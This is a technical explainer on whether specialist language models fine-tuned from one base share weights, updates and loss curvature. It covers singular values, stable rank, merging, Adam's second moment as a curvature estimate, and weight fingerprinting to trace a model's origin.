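# Do specialist models fine-tuned from one base share weight and curvature structure?

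## What could two specialists from one base have in common?

A base model is a large language model trained on a very large body of general text to predict the next token, which is a word or a piece of one. Training a base model costs much more than continuing to train an existing one, so companies and researchers often make several copies of one base model and train each further on one kind of data. Each copy becomes a specialist, for example in mathematics, code or following instructions. In 2025 and 2026, several research groups reported that specialists from one base still have a good deal in common, but the groups measured different things. Some compared the weights, which are the numbers that make up the model, and others compared how further training had changed them. One group compared the curvature of the loss, which is roughly how much worse the model performs when a given weight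 moves.

Developers usually make a specialist by supervised fine-tuning, which trains the base model on prompts paired with good answers. For each batch of examples, the training program computes the probability the model gives each answer token. The loss is the average negative logarithm of these probabilities, so it is low when the model gives the good answers high probability. The program then shifts every weight slightly in the direction that lowers the loss and moves on to the next batch.

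In *Harnessing Optimization Dynamics for Curvature-Informed Model Merging*, Mahdavinia, Mireshghallah and colleagues (2025) made five specialists in this way from Llama 3.1 8B, Meta's base model with about eight billion weights. They made one each for mathematics, coding, general instruction following, knowledge recall and precise instruction following. Their abilities differed widely. The mathematics specialist solved 31.6% of the problems in MATH, a benchmark of competition questions, while the other four solved between 17% and 20%. The coding specialist solved 78.8% of HumanEval, a set of short Python tasks, while the general and knowledge specialists solved none.

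### The seven matrices of a block

A Llama-style model is a stack of blocks with the same design (32 in Llama 3.1 8B), and most of its weights are in large matrices inside those blocks. *OneComp* (Ichikawa, Kimura and colleagues, 2026) describes seven such matrices per block, four in the attention layer and three in the feed-forward layer.

A block receives one vector for each token. In the attention layer, the query, key and value matrices turn each vector into a query, a key and a value. The model compares a token's query with the keys of that token and the tokens before it, converts the matches into proportions that sum to one, and mixes the values in those proportions. The output matrix then maps the mixture back to the original vector size, and the block adds the result to the token's input vector.

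The feed-forward layer expands each token's vector twice, once with the gate matrix and once with the up matrix. The gate result passes through a smooth function and then multiplies the up result entry by entry, so it controls how much of each entry gets through. The down matrix shrinks the product back to the original size. *The Spike, the Sparse and the Sink* (2026) describes attention as exchanging information between token positions and the feed-forward layer as handling each position independently. In Llama 3.1 8B, the three feed-forward matrices hold about four fifths of a block's weights, so a finding about attention alone leaves out most of the model's weights.

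### Updates, singular values and stable rank

For any one of these matrices, write W0 for its values in the base model and W for its values in the specialist. Then

W = W0 + D,

where D is the update, the change that fine-tuning made. D has the same shape as W0. Much of the literature strings the updates of all the matrices into one long list and calls it a task vector. Crisostomi (2026), in *Model Merging*, also keeps the update of each layer as a matrix, because a matrix has a structure that a list hides: it acts more strongly along some directions than along others.

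For example, an update with rows (2, 1) and (1, 2) turns the vector (1, 1) into (3, 3), which is three times as long, and leaves (1, −1) unchanged. Its singular values are these two stretching factors, 3 and 1. Every matrix has a list of singular values, ordered from the direction it stretches most to the one it stretches least, although the output generally points in a different direction from the input.

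The rank of a matrix is the number of singular values above zero, here 2. Stable rank, which also depends on their size, is the sum of the squared singular values divided by the largest squared one, here (9 + 1)/9, or about 1.1. If the rows are (2, 1.9) and (1.9, 2) instead, the singular values are 3.9 and 0.1. The rank is still 2, but the stable rank falls to 1.001 because the larger singular value now accounts for nearly all of the sum of squares.

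Real updates look very different under the two kinds of measure. In *Rank Measures of Fine-Tuning Updates Need a Noise Baseline*, Altaf (2026) fine-tuned Qwen2.5-0.5B on instruction data and counted the update's singular values larger than 1% of the biggest one. The count was 97% of the maximum possible, against 99.6% for a matrix of pure noise. The update's stable rank, however, was 4.5 times lower than that of noise. The results differ because the update has a few strong directions and a long tail of weak ones. A claim that specialists share low-rank structure should therefore include the measure used and its value for noise.

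Singular values also don't specify which directions a matrix stretches. If one matrix stretches only the first coordinate by 2 and another stretches only the second by 2, they have identical singular values but no stretched direction in common.

### Curvature

Hold every weight of a trained specialist fixed except one, and plot the loss against that weight. Near the trained value w*, the curve looks roughly like a parabola:

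loss(w) = loss(w*) + ½ · h · (w − w*)².

The number h is the curvature for that weight. If h is 2, moving the weight by 0.1 raises the loss by 0.01, which hardly matters. If h is 200, the same move raises the loss by 1, which is a severe drop in quality for a language model. The parabola is an idealisation, because fine-tuning usually stops before every weight has reached the bottom of its curve, but it still illustrates what curvature measures.

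The curvature of a model's loss depends on the data as well as the weights. With the same weights, the loss on mathematics problems and the loss on Python tasks can have different curvature. "The curvature of the mathematics specialist" therefore means the curvature of the mathematics loss around that specialist's weights.

A full account of curvature would also record how pairs of weights interact. For eight billion weights, that is a table of about 6 × 10¹⁹ entries, which is too large to store, so researchers who compare specialists usually keep one number per weight. Adam, the optimiser used in most fine-tuning runs, stores running averages of each weight's gradient and squared gradient, and Mahdavinia and colleagues use the squared-gradient average to estimate curvature. Merging combines the weights of several specialists into one model without further training, in the simplest case by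 taking their plain mean.

### Three claims that are easy to confuse

Two specialists from one base can be alike in their weights, their updates, or the curvature around them.

The claim that specialists share weight structure is the least surprising. Each specialist's weights are the base weights W0 plus a change from fine-tuning, which the survey *Model Merging in the Era of Large Language Models* (Song and Zheng, 2026) describes as typically small. Two specialists can therefore resemble each other simply because both still resemble the base model, whatever their fine-tuning did.

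The claim about updates is that fine-tuning on different data changed the weights along the same directions. Kaushik, Chaudhari and colleagues (2025) argue for a broad version of this claim in *The Universal Weight Subspace Hypothesis*. They analysed more than 1,200 models and concluded that networks with the same architecture converge to the same few directions, whatever their task or starting point.

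Two specialists could share curvature structure, meaning that the weights that are sensitive in one are also sensitive in the other. Mahdavinia and colleagues report "remarkably similar curvature structures" in both the attention and the feed-forward layers of their specialists.

None of these claims implies another. As an example, a base model has only two weights, (3, 0), and two specialists are made from it. A cosine of 1 means two lists of numbers point the same way, and a cosine of 0 means they are at right angles. Each curvature entry gives one value per weight, in order.

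| What the specialists share | Mathematics weights | Code weights | Cosine of weights | Cosine of updates | Mathematics curvature | Code curvature |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Weights only | (3.1, 0) | (3, 0.1) | 0.999 | 0 | (100, 1) | (1, 100) |
| Updates only | (3, 1) | (3, 9) | 0.6 | 1 | (100, 1) | (1, 100) |
| Curvature only | (7, 0) | (3, 4) | 0.6 | 0 | (100, 1) | (100, 1) |

In the top row the two specialists are almost the same model, but mathematics training moved only the first weight and code training only the second. The mathematics loss is also sensitive to the weight that barely affects the code loss. In the middle row both kinds of training increased the second weight, but code training moved it nine times as far, so the updates agree in direction while the finished weights have moved apart. In the bottom row the two losses have the same shape, but their minima are in different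 places. If you know which weight is sensitive in one specialist, you know which is sensitive in the other, but not where either specialist ended up.

The three are unlikely to be so cleanly separate in real models. Two specialists that barely differ from the base model, and whose data is similar-looking text, should also have similar curvature. A match in curvature may then reflect their common starting point more than anything they learned.

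Two updates can lie along the same line but change the weights in opposite directions. Subspace overlap, which measures whether the updates' strongest directions coincide, does not distinguish opposite updates from ones that point the same way, but the signed cosine does.

The question of whether specialists from one base share weight and curvature structure therefore has three answers, and each needs evidence from a different measurement.

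### Who needs the answer

People who merge models have the most direct interest in whether specialists share structure. Running five specialists means storing and serving five models, while a merged model costs no more to run than one of them. According to Crisostomi, roughly 30% of the models on the Open LLM Leaderboard, a public ranking run by the model-sharing site Hugging Face, are merged.

Merging gave mixed results in *Can One Adapted Model Do It All?* (2026), which tested customer-support specialists. Averaging a specialist half and half with its base model made it more robust on other tasks. For models of four billion weights or more, this lowered the specialist's scores on its own tasks by at most 2.6 points. Merging several specialists did not match one model trained jointly on all the tasks, and merging four specialists instead of three did not raise the average score.

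Theories of when merging works involve both distance and curvature. Song and Zheng give a bound for two models under a single loss. If the curvature of that loss never exceeds L, the loss at the midpoint of the two models is at most L/8 times their squared distance above the average of their two losses. Mahdavinia and colleagues propose that plain averaging works as well as it does because the specialists share curvature. If two specialists have the same curvature at a weight, a merge that counts each in proportion to its curvature is the same as plain averaging there.

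The claims about weights and updates matter more to people who store models. By 2025, fine-tuned models made up 99.6% of the models on Hugging Face and 99.1% of the storage used by models there, according to *TensorDex* (Lan, Wang and colleagues, 2026). A storage system can save space by keeping one model in full and recording only how the others differ from it. For five variants of Qwen2.5-3B, recording each one as a difference from the base model cut storage by 29%. Choosing the best reference for each variant cut it by 47%, so for some variants another variant was a better reference than the base. If updates also share a small set of directions, as Kaushik and colleagues argue, a storage system could keep those directions once and store only a short list of coefficients for each specialist.

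Auditors want to know which base a finished model came from because licence and supply-chain checks depend on it, but the documentation often omits this. Lan and colleagues examined about 2.75 million model repositories and found usable base-model information in only 25.8% of them. In *Who Built This Model?*, Chen, Shang and Liu (2026) try to recover a model's origin from its weights alone. They compute the Frobenius norm of each weight matrix, arrange the norms by layer, and correlate the resulting profiles of two models. Across more than 110 pairs of models, those with a common base scored highest, models of different sizes from one series came next, and independently trained models scored lowest.

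A model's published base can also differ from the checkpoint it was fine-tuned from. Altaf compared the fine-tuned version of OLMo 2 1B, an openly documented model, with the main release of its base model and found a cosine of 0.00 between their weights. The real parent appears to be a checkpoint published on a side branch, whose weights have a cosine of 0.995 with the fine-tuned model's. The difference between the two unrelated models still looked like an ordinary update. Its stable rank was 0.077 of the maximum, compared with 0.080 for the difference from the apparent parent.

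## How much of the base model's weights does a specialist keep?

Some fine-tuned models keep almost all of their base model's weights, while others change them by about as much as the weights' size. Altaf measured the change in thirteen pairs of released models with up to eight billion weights. In seven pairs, the later model is an instruct release, which its developer trained to follow instructions and chat. Three pairs are successive training stages of OLMo 2 1B. The other three each consist of a base model and a specialist from Alibaba's Qwen2.5 family, one for mathematics and two for code.

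Altaf reports the size of each update relative to the starting weights, measured as the Frobenius norm of D divided by that of W0. The Frobenius norm is the square root of the sum of a matrix's squared entries. The last column gives the share of weights stored with exactly the same value in both models.

| Later model (and starting point, if not the base) | Relative size of update | Weights with identical stored values |
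|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-1.5B instruct | 1.2% | 14.0% |
| SmolLM2-1.7B instruct | 6.2% | 3.1% |
| SmolLM2-360M instruct | 7.6% | 2.7% |
| Qwen2.5-0.5B instruct | 7.8% | 2.2% |
| SmolLM2-135M instruct | 8.1% | 2.5% |
| Qwen3-8B | 8.4% | 2.1% |
| Qwen3-0.6B | 12.7% | 1.5% |
| OLMo 2 1B after supervised fine-tuning | 9.8% | 0.0% |
| OLMo 2 1B after preference training (from the supervised model) | 0.4% | 38.8% |
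| OLMo 2 1B after reinforcement learning (from the preference-trained model) | 0.3% | 51.6% |
| Qwen2.5-Coder-0.5B | 89% | 0.2% |
| Qwen2.5-Coder-1.5B | 92% | 0.1% |
| Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B | 156% | 0.1% |

The cosine similarity between the two models' weights is at least 0.99 for the instruct releases and the OLMo stages, but between 0.20 and 0.60 for the three Qwen specialists. Altaf notes that these specialists were trained on far more data than the instruct releases.

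If the update is at right angles to the base weights and r is its relative size, the cosine between the base and specialist weights is 1/√(1 + r²). An update of 10% then gives 0.995, which fits the instruct releases. An update of 90% would give 0.74, but the two code specialists have cosines of 0.60 or less, so their updates must point partly against the base weights. By this arithmetic, a code specialist contains its base weights scaled down to about 60% or less, plus a large change at right angles to them.

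When Altaf fine-tuned Qwen2.5-0.5B, the number of training steps affected how far the weights moved from the base model more than the subject did. Instruction data moved the weights by a Frobenius norm of 10.4 in about 1,840 steps. Python code moved them by 6.3 in a run of about 680 steps and by 10.1 in a run of about 1,820. Wikipedia text with its words in random order moved them by 12.3, even though a model can learn little from it beyond word frequencies, so the distance is a poor guide to how much a model has learned.

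Rounding partly explains the identical values in the table. Developers usually release models in bf16, a 16-bit number format that keeps 8 significant binary digits, so rounding can erase a very small change to a weight. This can also happen during training. In Altaf's first runs, which kept the weights in bf16 throughout, 77% to 98% of the weights never changed.

Specialists therefore lie at very different distances from the base. This matters for merging because the bound in Song and Zheng's survey on the extra loss at the midpoint of two models grows with the square of the distance between them. If one pair's updates are nine times as large as another pair's, and the angle between the updates is the same in both pairs, the bound is 81 times as large. A result for lightly fine-tuned specialists may not hold for models like Qwen2.5-Math.

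### Why similar spectra prove little

Researchers also compare models by their spectra, the lists of singular values of their weight matrices. A lightly fine-tuned model has nearly the same large singular values as its base, but this follows from the small size of the update. By Weyl's inequality, adding an update D to the base weights W0 changes each singular value by at most the largest singular value of D.

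Suppose W0 has singular values 100, 50 and 1, and s is 2. The fine-tuned matrix must have one singular value between 98 and 102, one between 48 and 52, and one between 0 and 3. The two large values can change by at most 4%, but the smallest could triple, so the theorem doesn't determine how a measure that depends on all the singular values will change.

One such measure is the effective rank, which is the exponential of the entropy of the singular values after each is divided by their sum. Four equal singular values give an effective rank of 4, while 3 and 1 give about 1.75. Wu and colleagues found that the effective rank of the weights hardly changes when a base model is trained into an instruct model, and they took this as evidence that such training is superficial.

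Altaf reproduced the measurement on Qwen3-0.6B, where the update that turns the base model into the instruct model changed the effective rank by 0.13%. The update raised the score on GSM8K, a set of school mathematics word problems, from 59.5% to 64.5%. Altaf then added random matrices to the base model instead, scaled to match the size of the real update to each weight matrix. These changed the effective rank by only 0.5%, but the score fell to between 4% and 6%. This happened whether the matrices were purely random or had the real update's singular values in random directions.

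Some of the damaged models' answers ran into the length limit, but that doesn't explain the collapse. Only 7% to 8% of the answers they finished were right, compared with 63% for the undamaged base model. Altaf tested only one model on one benchmark, but that is enough to show that a model can lose most of its accuracy while its effective rank barely changes.

Across the seven instruct releases, real updates changed the effective rank 1.6 to 3.8 times less than random updates of the same size. Both changes were 0.5% or less, so the effect of the real updates is noticeable only in comparison with random ones.

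The cosine has a similar weakness. The real update for Qwen3-0.6B is 12.7% of the size of the weights, and a random update of that size leaves a cosine of about 0.99 with the base. The ruined model is therefore as close to its base by cosine as the working instruct model is. A high cosine is good evidence that one model descends from another, but weak evidence that the descendant has kept the base model's abilities.

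### Checking that a model descends from its stated base

Altaf compared 112 attention and feed-forward matrices in the fine-tuned OLMo 2 1B with those in the main release of its base, and found a cosine of 0.00 across all of them. The two models therefore didn't even start training from the same random weights. The fine-tuned model's parent appears to be the final checkpoint of the third of three further training runs, which OLMo's developers published on side branches. Checkpoints from the first two runs, which the documentation describes as exploratory, are almost as close to the fine-tuned model, with a cosine of 0.991. The documentation doesn't explain the mismatch, and Altaf had not confirmed its cause with the developers.

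Since stable rank did not reveal the error, anyone who studies an update should first compute the cosine between the two models, which takes almost no compute. But in the OLMo case, a cosine threshold of 0.99 would have accepted a checkpoint from any of the three runs, so finding the exact parent requires comparing all the candidates.

Low cosines are harder to interpret. In *Spectral Signatures of Large Language Models*, Zhang, Liu and colleagues (2026) report a weight cosine of 0.27 between Llama 2 7B and Mistral 7B, which they class as unrelated. That is higher than the lowest value among Altaf's Qwen specialists, 0.20. The cosine can also miss a real relationship, because reordering the hidden units of a feed-forward layer consistently across its three matrices changes the weights but not the model's output. When Zhang and colleagues did this to Llama 2 7B, the cosine between the original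 and reordered matrices fell to 0.00.

### Finding a base from layer statistics

To get around these problems, several groups summarise each layer with a single number, often called a fingerprint, and compare how that number changes with depth. Yoon, Chun and colleagues (2025), in *Intrinsic Fingerprint of LLMs*, use the standard deviation of the weights in each layer's query, key, value and output attention matrices. This gives four sequences per model, each with one number per layer. They rescale each sequence to mean zero and variance one, then correlate it with the matching sequence from another model. They stretch the shorter sequence by interpolation if the models have different numbers of layers.

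This is nearly the same measurement Chen, Shang and Liu use, because when a matrix's weights average close to zero, their standard deviation is about the Frobenius norm divided by the square root of the number of weights.

Yoon and colleagues first checked their method on models with documented origins. The curves for Llama-3.1-Nemotron-70B-Instruct were virtually identical to those of its base, Llama 3.1 70B. Two reasoning models made from Qwen2.5-7B also kept their base model's pattern, as did Qwen1.5-MoE-A2.7B, which Alibaba made by upcycling a smaller dense model. Upcycling turns a dense model into a mixture-of-experts model and then continues its training. A mixture-of-experts model has several parallel feed-forward networks in a layer and sends each token through only some of them.

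They then applied the method to Pangu Pro MoE, a mixture-of-experts model with 72 billion weights that Huawei released on 30 June 2025. Its correlations with Alibaba's Qwen2.5-14B were 0.867 for the query matrices, 0.928 for key, 0.939 for value and 0.973 for output, averaging 0.927. Most pairs in their comparison of twelve models scored between 0.3 and 0.7. They concluded that Huawei had upcycled Qwen2.5-14B instead of training a model from scratch.

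### Huawei's reply and the strength of the evidence

Huawei's Noah's Ark Lab rejected the claim on 5 July, one day after the analysis appeared. The lab denied having built the model by continuing to train another company's, and pointed to its own architectural innovations (Reuters, *Huawei's AI lab denies that one of its Pangu models copied Alibaba's Qwen*, 2025). The analysis had also pointed to a copyright notice of Alibaba's Qwen team in Huawei's published code (zhangxinyue, TMTPost, 2025). Huawei replied that it had properly licensed and marked all open-source components (The Decoder, *Huawei pushes back on AI model plagiarism claims*). The notice is evidence that Huawei reused code, which companies can do without reusing anyone's weights.

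The original analysis then disappeared from GitHub. A copy posted by sweetsky123, in *LLM-Fingerprint*, adds comparisons showing that Pangu and Qwen2.5-14B also have similar patterns in the attention layers' bias terms, which are constants added to the queries, keys and values, and in the weights of the normalisation layers. According to the copy, one or two such overlaps could be coincidence, so its argument depends on how many there are. But the comparisons aren't fully independent, because two developers using similar training methods could produce several similar patterns at once.

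The main weakness is that nobody knew how often independently trained models reach a correlation of 0.927. Yoon and colleagues found correlations from 0.4 to 0.9 within the Qwen family, so the Pangu score was only slightly above that range. They calculated p-values for their correlations, but the usual calculation treats layers as independent data points. Their method assumes the standard deviation changes smoothly from layer to layer, and two smooth curves can match closely by chance much more easily than two sets of independent points.

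The method works well on documented cases. *Matrix-Driven Identification and Reconstruction of LLM Weight Homology* (Zhang and Goldstein, 2025) tested it on LeaFBench, a benchmark for methods that trace models to their source. It classified 99.6% of cases correctly and found 99.2% of the related models while wrongly flagging 1% of the unrelated ones. But Zhang and Goldstein note that LeaFBench leaves out some kinds of derived models, including pruned and enlarged ones, so these results are weaker evidence for a claim about upcycling.

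Zhang and colleagues compared Pangu Pro MoE with several possible sources using a different statistic. For each of the seven weight matrices W in a block, they estimated how quickly the largest eigenvalues of WᵀW (the squared singular values of W) decay. They then ranked the layers by this rate, correlated the rankings of two models, and averaged the correlations over the seven matrices. Pangu's average correlation was 0.91 with Qwen2.5-14B, 0.84 with Qwen2.5-Coder-14B, 0.30 with the older Qwen1.5-14B and 0.04 with Llama 2 13B.

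Pangu's score of 0.91 supports the claim that it is linked to Qwen2.5, but less strongly than it first appears. Zhang and colleagues describe Pangu as derived from the Qwen2.5-14B family before they run the test, and use it to show that their method works on mixture-of-experts models. In another test, Llama 2 7B scored 0.92 with the original LLaMA 7B, although they class the two models as unrelated and the cosine between the models' weights was only 0.01. Two models can therefore score 0.91 without a shared origin, although LLaMA and Llama 2 come from the same company, and Pangu and Qwen do not.

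### How reliable spectral fingerprints are

The same method identified the right base for 126 of 128 derived models (98.44%). The task was to pick the closest match from eight base models, with no option to answer "none of them". An auditor who doesn't know whether the true base is on the list faces a harder problem.

A spectral fingerprint also survives changes that ruin a model's performance. Zhang and colleagues added random noise twice as large as the weights of Llama 2 7B, and the fingerprint's similarity to the original was still 0.96. Zhang and Goldstein added noise only to the embedding matrix of Llama 3.2 3B. Noise as large as the embedding weights cut the model's score on MMLU, a multiple-choice knowledge test, from 54.1% to 26.0%, which is close to guessing. The fingerprint's robustness helps trace a model's origin, but a close match doesn't show that a specialist has kept any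 of its base model's abilities.

He, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Model-intrinsic, Weight-level, and Training-free Spectral Fingerprinting for Large Language Models*, compare models using only the gate matrices of their feed-forward layers. They compute the effective rank of each gate matrix from its 128 largest singular values and average the ranks within eight groups of layers. The score for two models is the squared correlation between their eight averages. Qwen2.5-7B scored 0.973 with Qwen2.5-Coder-7B and 0.986 with Qwen2.5-Math-7B. The highest score among 14 unrelated pairs was 0.229.

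If the updates to the Coder and Math models are as large relative to the weights as those Altaf measured in the smaller Qwen specialists, Weyl's inequality can't account for the two models' high scores. The close match would then suggest that long specialist training preserves how effective rank varies with depth.

Related and unrelated pairs were harder to tell apart in a larger test. With a cut-off of 0.9, He and colleagues found 27 of 30 related pairs and wrongly flagged 4 of 90 unrelated ones. Comparing eight numbers per model leaves a fair amount of room for chance matches, and an auditor who searches thousands of models would get many false alarms at that rate.

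Someone could also attack the fingerprint to hide a model's origin. He et al. changed the gate matrices of Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct by 2% of their size, concentrating the change in four strong directions. The score against the base fell to 0.652, while the model's perplexity, a measure of how badly it predicts text, rose by 12.4%. A milder attack lowered the score to 0.891, just below the cut-off, and raised perplexity by 3.1%. Random changes of 2% left the score near 1. Earlier methods are also vulnerable. *Independence Tests for Language Models* describes ways to alter a model to evade HuRef, which compares the cosines of products of weight matrices.

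### A test with a probability attached

To address the problem of chance matches, Zhang and Goldstein start with the embedding matrix, which stores one vector for each token in the vocabulary. They look for the rotation or reflection that best maps one model's token vectors onto the other's. If the models are unrelated, this mapping should be random. If one descends from the other, the mapping should leave each coordinate almost where it was or only reorder the coordinates.

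To measure this, they find the reordering that best matches the mapping, undo it, and add up the diagonal entries of what remains. A perfect match gives a total c equal to n, the number of coordinates. For unrelated models, the probability of a total of at least c is at most about

n! · exp(−c²/2),

where n! is the number of possible reorderings and corrects for choosing the best one. With 896 coordinates, the total has to exceed about 102 before the bound drops below 1. Related models usually score far above this, and the bound then becomes extraordinarily small.

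The test can also work when the vocabulary changes, as it does between Qwen and Pangu. Zhang and Goldstein deleted the token vectors of Qwen2.5-0.5B, replaced them with zero vectors for a different vocabulary, and continued training. After 1.64 billion tokens the total was 94.5, too low to count as a match. After 3.28 billion it was 179.6, which gives a probability bound of about 10⁻⁴⁷⁵⁰. They also included Pangu Pro MoE in a comparison of 25 models and listed its origin as unclear.

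The method got every case in LeaFBench right, but it can't yet identify the closest relative among several related models. So it would not by itself have resolved the OLMo case, where three sister runs all resembled the fine-tuned model.

Zhang and Goldstein also tested whether training on the same data is enough to produce a match. They trained four models with 291 million weights each, one for each combination of two random starting points and two datasets (general web text and mathematical web pages). Models with the same starting point matched even when trained on different data. Models with different starting points did not match, even when trained on the same data, although their attention layers developed some similar patterns.

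## How can an optimiser's records measure curvature?

Measuring curvature directly for eight billion weights takes a lot of extra computation after training. Mahdavinia and colleagues avoided this by using the averages of squared gradients that Adam had stored by the end of each run. A gradient is the slope of the loss, and curvature is how fast that slope changes, so an average of squared gradients measures curvature only under certain conditions.

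### What Adam stores

At each training step, the program computes a gradient g for every weight, which is how fast the batch's average loss would rise if that weight increased. Adam then updates two running averages for the weight: m, the average of g, and v, the average of g². The average v is the second moment:

v(new) = β · v(old) + (1 − β) · g².

With the default β of 0.999, Adam keeps 99.9% of the old value of v and adds 0.1% of the latest squared gradient. It then moves the weight by the learning rate times m/√v, so weights with large and small gradients move by similar amounts.

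Developers rarely publish v. Mahdavinia and colleagues saved it for all five of their specialists, and each copy takes 29.9 GB. The paper that introduced Adam described v as an approximation to the Fisher information of each weight, but Li, Dangel and colleagues (2025) point out in *Fishers for Free?* that that paper gave no evidence for this.

### The Hessian and two kinds of Fisher information

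The Hessian is the matrix of second derivatives of the average loss. Its diagonal holds the curvature along each weight, and the other entries hold the interactions between pairs of weights.

The Fisher information is an average of squared gradients of the model's log-probabilities. The true Fisher takes prompts from the training data and averages over the model's possible answers, weighted by the probability the model gives each one. The empirical Fisher uses the answers in the training data instead.

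| Quantity | What it averages | Where the answers come from | Weights at which it applies |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hessian | Second derivatives of the loss | Training data | Final weights |
| True Fisher | Squared gradients of single answers | The model's predictions | Final weights |
| Empirical Fisher | Squared gradients of single answers | Training data | Final weights |
| Adam's v | Squared gradients of whole batches | Training data | The changing weights of many recent steps |

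A model with a single weight w shows how the gradient and second derivative of a loss can differ. The model answers "yes" with probability p = 1/(1 + e^(−w)) and "no" otherwise. The gradient of its loss is p − 1 when the right answer is "yes" and p when it is "no". The second derivative is p(1 − p) in both cases.

If p is 0.9, the Hessian is 0.09, and so is the true Fisher, because 0.9 × 0.1² + 0.1 × 0.9² = 0.09. The empirical Fisher depends on how often "yes" is right in the data. It is also 0.09 if "yes" is right 90% of the time, but it is 0.33 if "yes" is right 60% of the time and 0.01 if "yes" is always right. The curvature is the same in all three cases, but the estimate ranges from a ninth of the true value to almost four times it.

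All the per-weight measures also leave out the Hessian's off-diagonal entries. *Understanding Adam Requires Better Rotation Dependent Assumptions* (2024) found that in a transformer, the many small entries outside the large diagonal blocks together cause most of the change in the gradient as the weights move. A merge moves billions of weights at once, so even the exact curvature of every weight would not fully describe its effect.

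### From the Hessian to Adam's record

Mahdavinia and colleagues start from the Hessian. A language model gives every token in its vocabulary a raw score, called a logit, and then converts the logits into probabilities. By the chain rule, the Hessian is the sum of two averages over the data:

H = average of (Jᵀ S J) + average of (Σ rⱼ Bⱼ).

Here J contains the slope of each logit with respect to each weight, and S is the curvature of the loss with respect to the logits. The residual rⱼ is the model's probability for token j, minus 1 if j is the correct token. Bⱼ is the curvature of logit j with respect to the weights.

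The paper first assumes that the logits change almost linearly with the weights late in training. Bⱼ is then close to zero, so only the first average remains. To support this assumption, the paper cites earlier work in which a network's linear approximation stabilised near the end of training.

Kunstner, Balles and Hennig (2019) explain in *Limitations of the Empirical Fisher Approximation for Natural Gradient Descent* that the remaining average is exactly the true Fisher. S depends on the model's probabilities but not on which token is right, so the average is the same whether the answers come from the data or from the model.

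The second assumption is perfect calibration: for every prompt, the model's probabilities equal the true frequencies of the possible answers. Averaging squared gradients over the answers in the data then gives the same result as averaging over answers sampled from the model, so the empirical Fisher equals the true Fisher. This assumption is much stronger than ordinary calibration, which only requires that events given a 70% chance happen 70% of the time. A weather forecaster could meet that weaker standard by predicting the long-run average chance of rain every day.

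If the model is perfectly calibrated, the linearity assumption is unnecessary. Each residual rⱼ then averages to zero for every prompt, so the second term of the Hessian vanishes however nonlinear the logits are. Thomas, Pedregosa and colleagues (2019), in *On the interplay between noise and curvature*, likewise note that all three matrices are equal when the model's distribution matches the data's. Linearity therefore matters only to the extent that calibration fails.

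The last step goes from single answers to batches. Adam squares the average gradient of a batch, whereas the empirical Fisher averages the squared gradients of single examples. Squaring the average of b gradients produces b² products, of which b multiply an example's gradient by itself and the rest multiply the gradients of two different examples. For independent examples, the expected result is

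(1/b) · average of g² + (1 − 1/b) · (average g)².

If the average gradient is zero, as perfect calibration implies, only the first term remains and v is the empirical Fisher divided by the batch size. Mahdavinia and colleagues used a batch size of 128, and dividing every weight's value by 128 doesn't change the pattern across weights.

Even a small average gradient can make the squared batch gradient, multiplied by the batch size, overestimate the empirical Fisher. Suppose a weight's gradients vary from example to example with a standard deviation of 1 around an average of 0.1. The empirical Fisher is 1.01. The expected squared gradient of a batch of 128 is 0.01 + 1/128, or about 0.018, and multiplying by 128 gives 2.28, more than twice the empirical Fisher.

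Sampling the answers from the model avoids the problem because it makes the average gradient zero at any stage of training. *Why GRPO Needs Normalization* (2026), a paper on reinforcement learning, estimates the Fisher from batches this way. Ordinary fine-tuning uses the dataset's answers, so v may partly measure how fast the loss was still falling along each weight.

### The case against the empirical Fisher

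Kunstner and colleagues argue against treating the empirical Fisher as curvature in most cases. It uses the training answers rather than answers drawn from the model's predictions, so despite its name it is not a sample estimate of the Fisher. Even near a minimum, it approximates the Fisher only if the model can match the true distribution of answers and there is enough data, relative to the model's capacity, for training to find that match.

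Logistic regression, a simple classifier that implicitly assumes the two classes have the same spread, illustrates the first condition. The empirical Fisher at the minimum approximated the true Fisher well when this assumption was true, but the two could differ arbitrarily when it was false, even with a lot of data. The classifiers with the false assumption were right at least 85% of the time, compared with 73% for the one with the true assumption, so high accuracy doesn't show that the empirical Fisher is reliable.

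Large networks are flexible enough to meet the first condition but may memorise their training data and fail the second. In the one-weight model, if "yes" is always right and p reaches 0.99, the curvature is 0.0099 and the empirical Fisher is 0.0001, about a hundredth of it. This is probably a smaller problem for specialists that see each example once.

Kunstner and colleagues suggest that the empirical Fisher is useful in training mainly because it measures noise in the gradient, so an optimiser can take smaller steps where the gradient is noisy. *Kronecker-factored Approximate Curvature (KFAC) From Scratch* (2025), a tutorial on curvature methods, gives the same explanation for Adam's success. Kunstner and colleagues recommend the true Fisher over the empirical one. Researchers can estimate the true Fisher with the same amount of computation by sampling one answer per prompt from the model.

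Measurements in small networks are more encouraging. Thomas and colleagues trained five kinds of classifier, from logistic regression to small convolutional networks, on images shrunk to 7 × 7 grey pixels. The networks were small enough to compute the Hessian, the true Fisher and the empirical Fisher exactly. Early in training the Hessian resembled neither Fisher, but all three matrices soon had very high cosine similarity. The Hessian and true Fisher were also close in size, whereas the empirical Fisher was larger. The gap between the two Fishers could be large even when the training loss was low.

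Theory also suggests that the pattern is more reliable than the scale. In *Adam or Gauss-Newton?*, Liu, Bansal and colleagues (2025) found that, for linear regression with a gradient from one example at a time, Adam's scaling matched the square root of the curvature up to a factor that depends on the loss. If this carries over to language models, a specialist with a higher loss would have larger values of v throughout, even where its curvature is the same. With gradients from the whole dataset, the match broke down because v mainly reflected the squared average gradient.

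No later work has overturned the criticism. *An Improved Empirical Fisher Approximation for Natural Gradient Descent* (2024) accepts it and tries to fix the method. Research on merging is less consistent. *Data-Free Layer-Adaptive Merging via Fisher Information for Long-to-Short Reasoning LLMs* (2026) treats the Fisher as equal to the Hessian at a minimum, then estimates the Fisher from random tokens, which follow neither the data's distribution nor the model's. *Towards Efficient Reasoning in LLM-Based Recommender Systems via Model Merging* (2026) uses real calibration data and describes the empirical Fisher as a practical surrogate that equals neither the true Fisher nor the Hessian.

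### Had the specialists reached a minimum?

Mahdavinia and colleagues trained each specialist for one epoch, a single pass through its data, so the number of training steps is its example count divided by the batch size. The last two columns of the table follow from the formula for v, with Adam's default β of 0.999. These figures are calculated from the published settings, and the paper does not report them.

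| Specialist | Examples | Steps | Total weight of all gradients in v | Share of that weight from the first half of training |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Precise instruction following | 29,980 | 234 | 21% | 47% |
| Knowledge recall | 104,982 | 820 | 56% | 40% |
| General instruction following | 116,871 | 913 | 60% | 39% |
| Coding | 142,275 | 1,111 | 67% | 36% |
| Mathematics | 334,252 | 2,611 | 93% | 21% |

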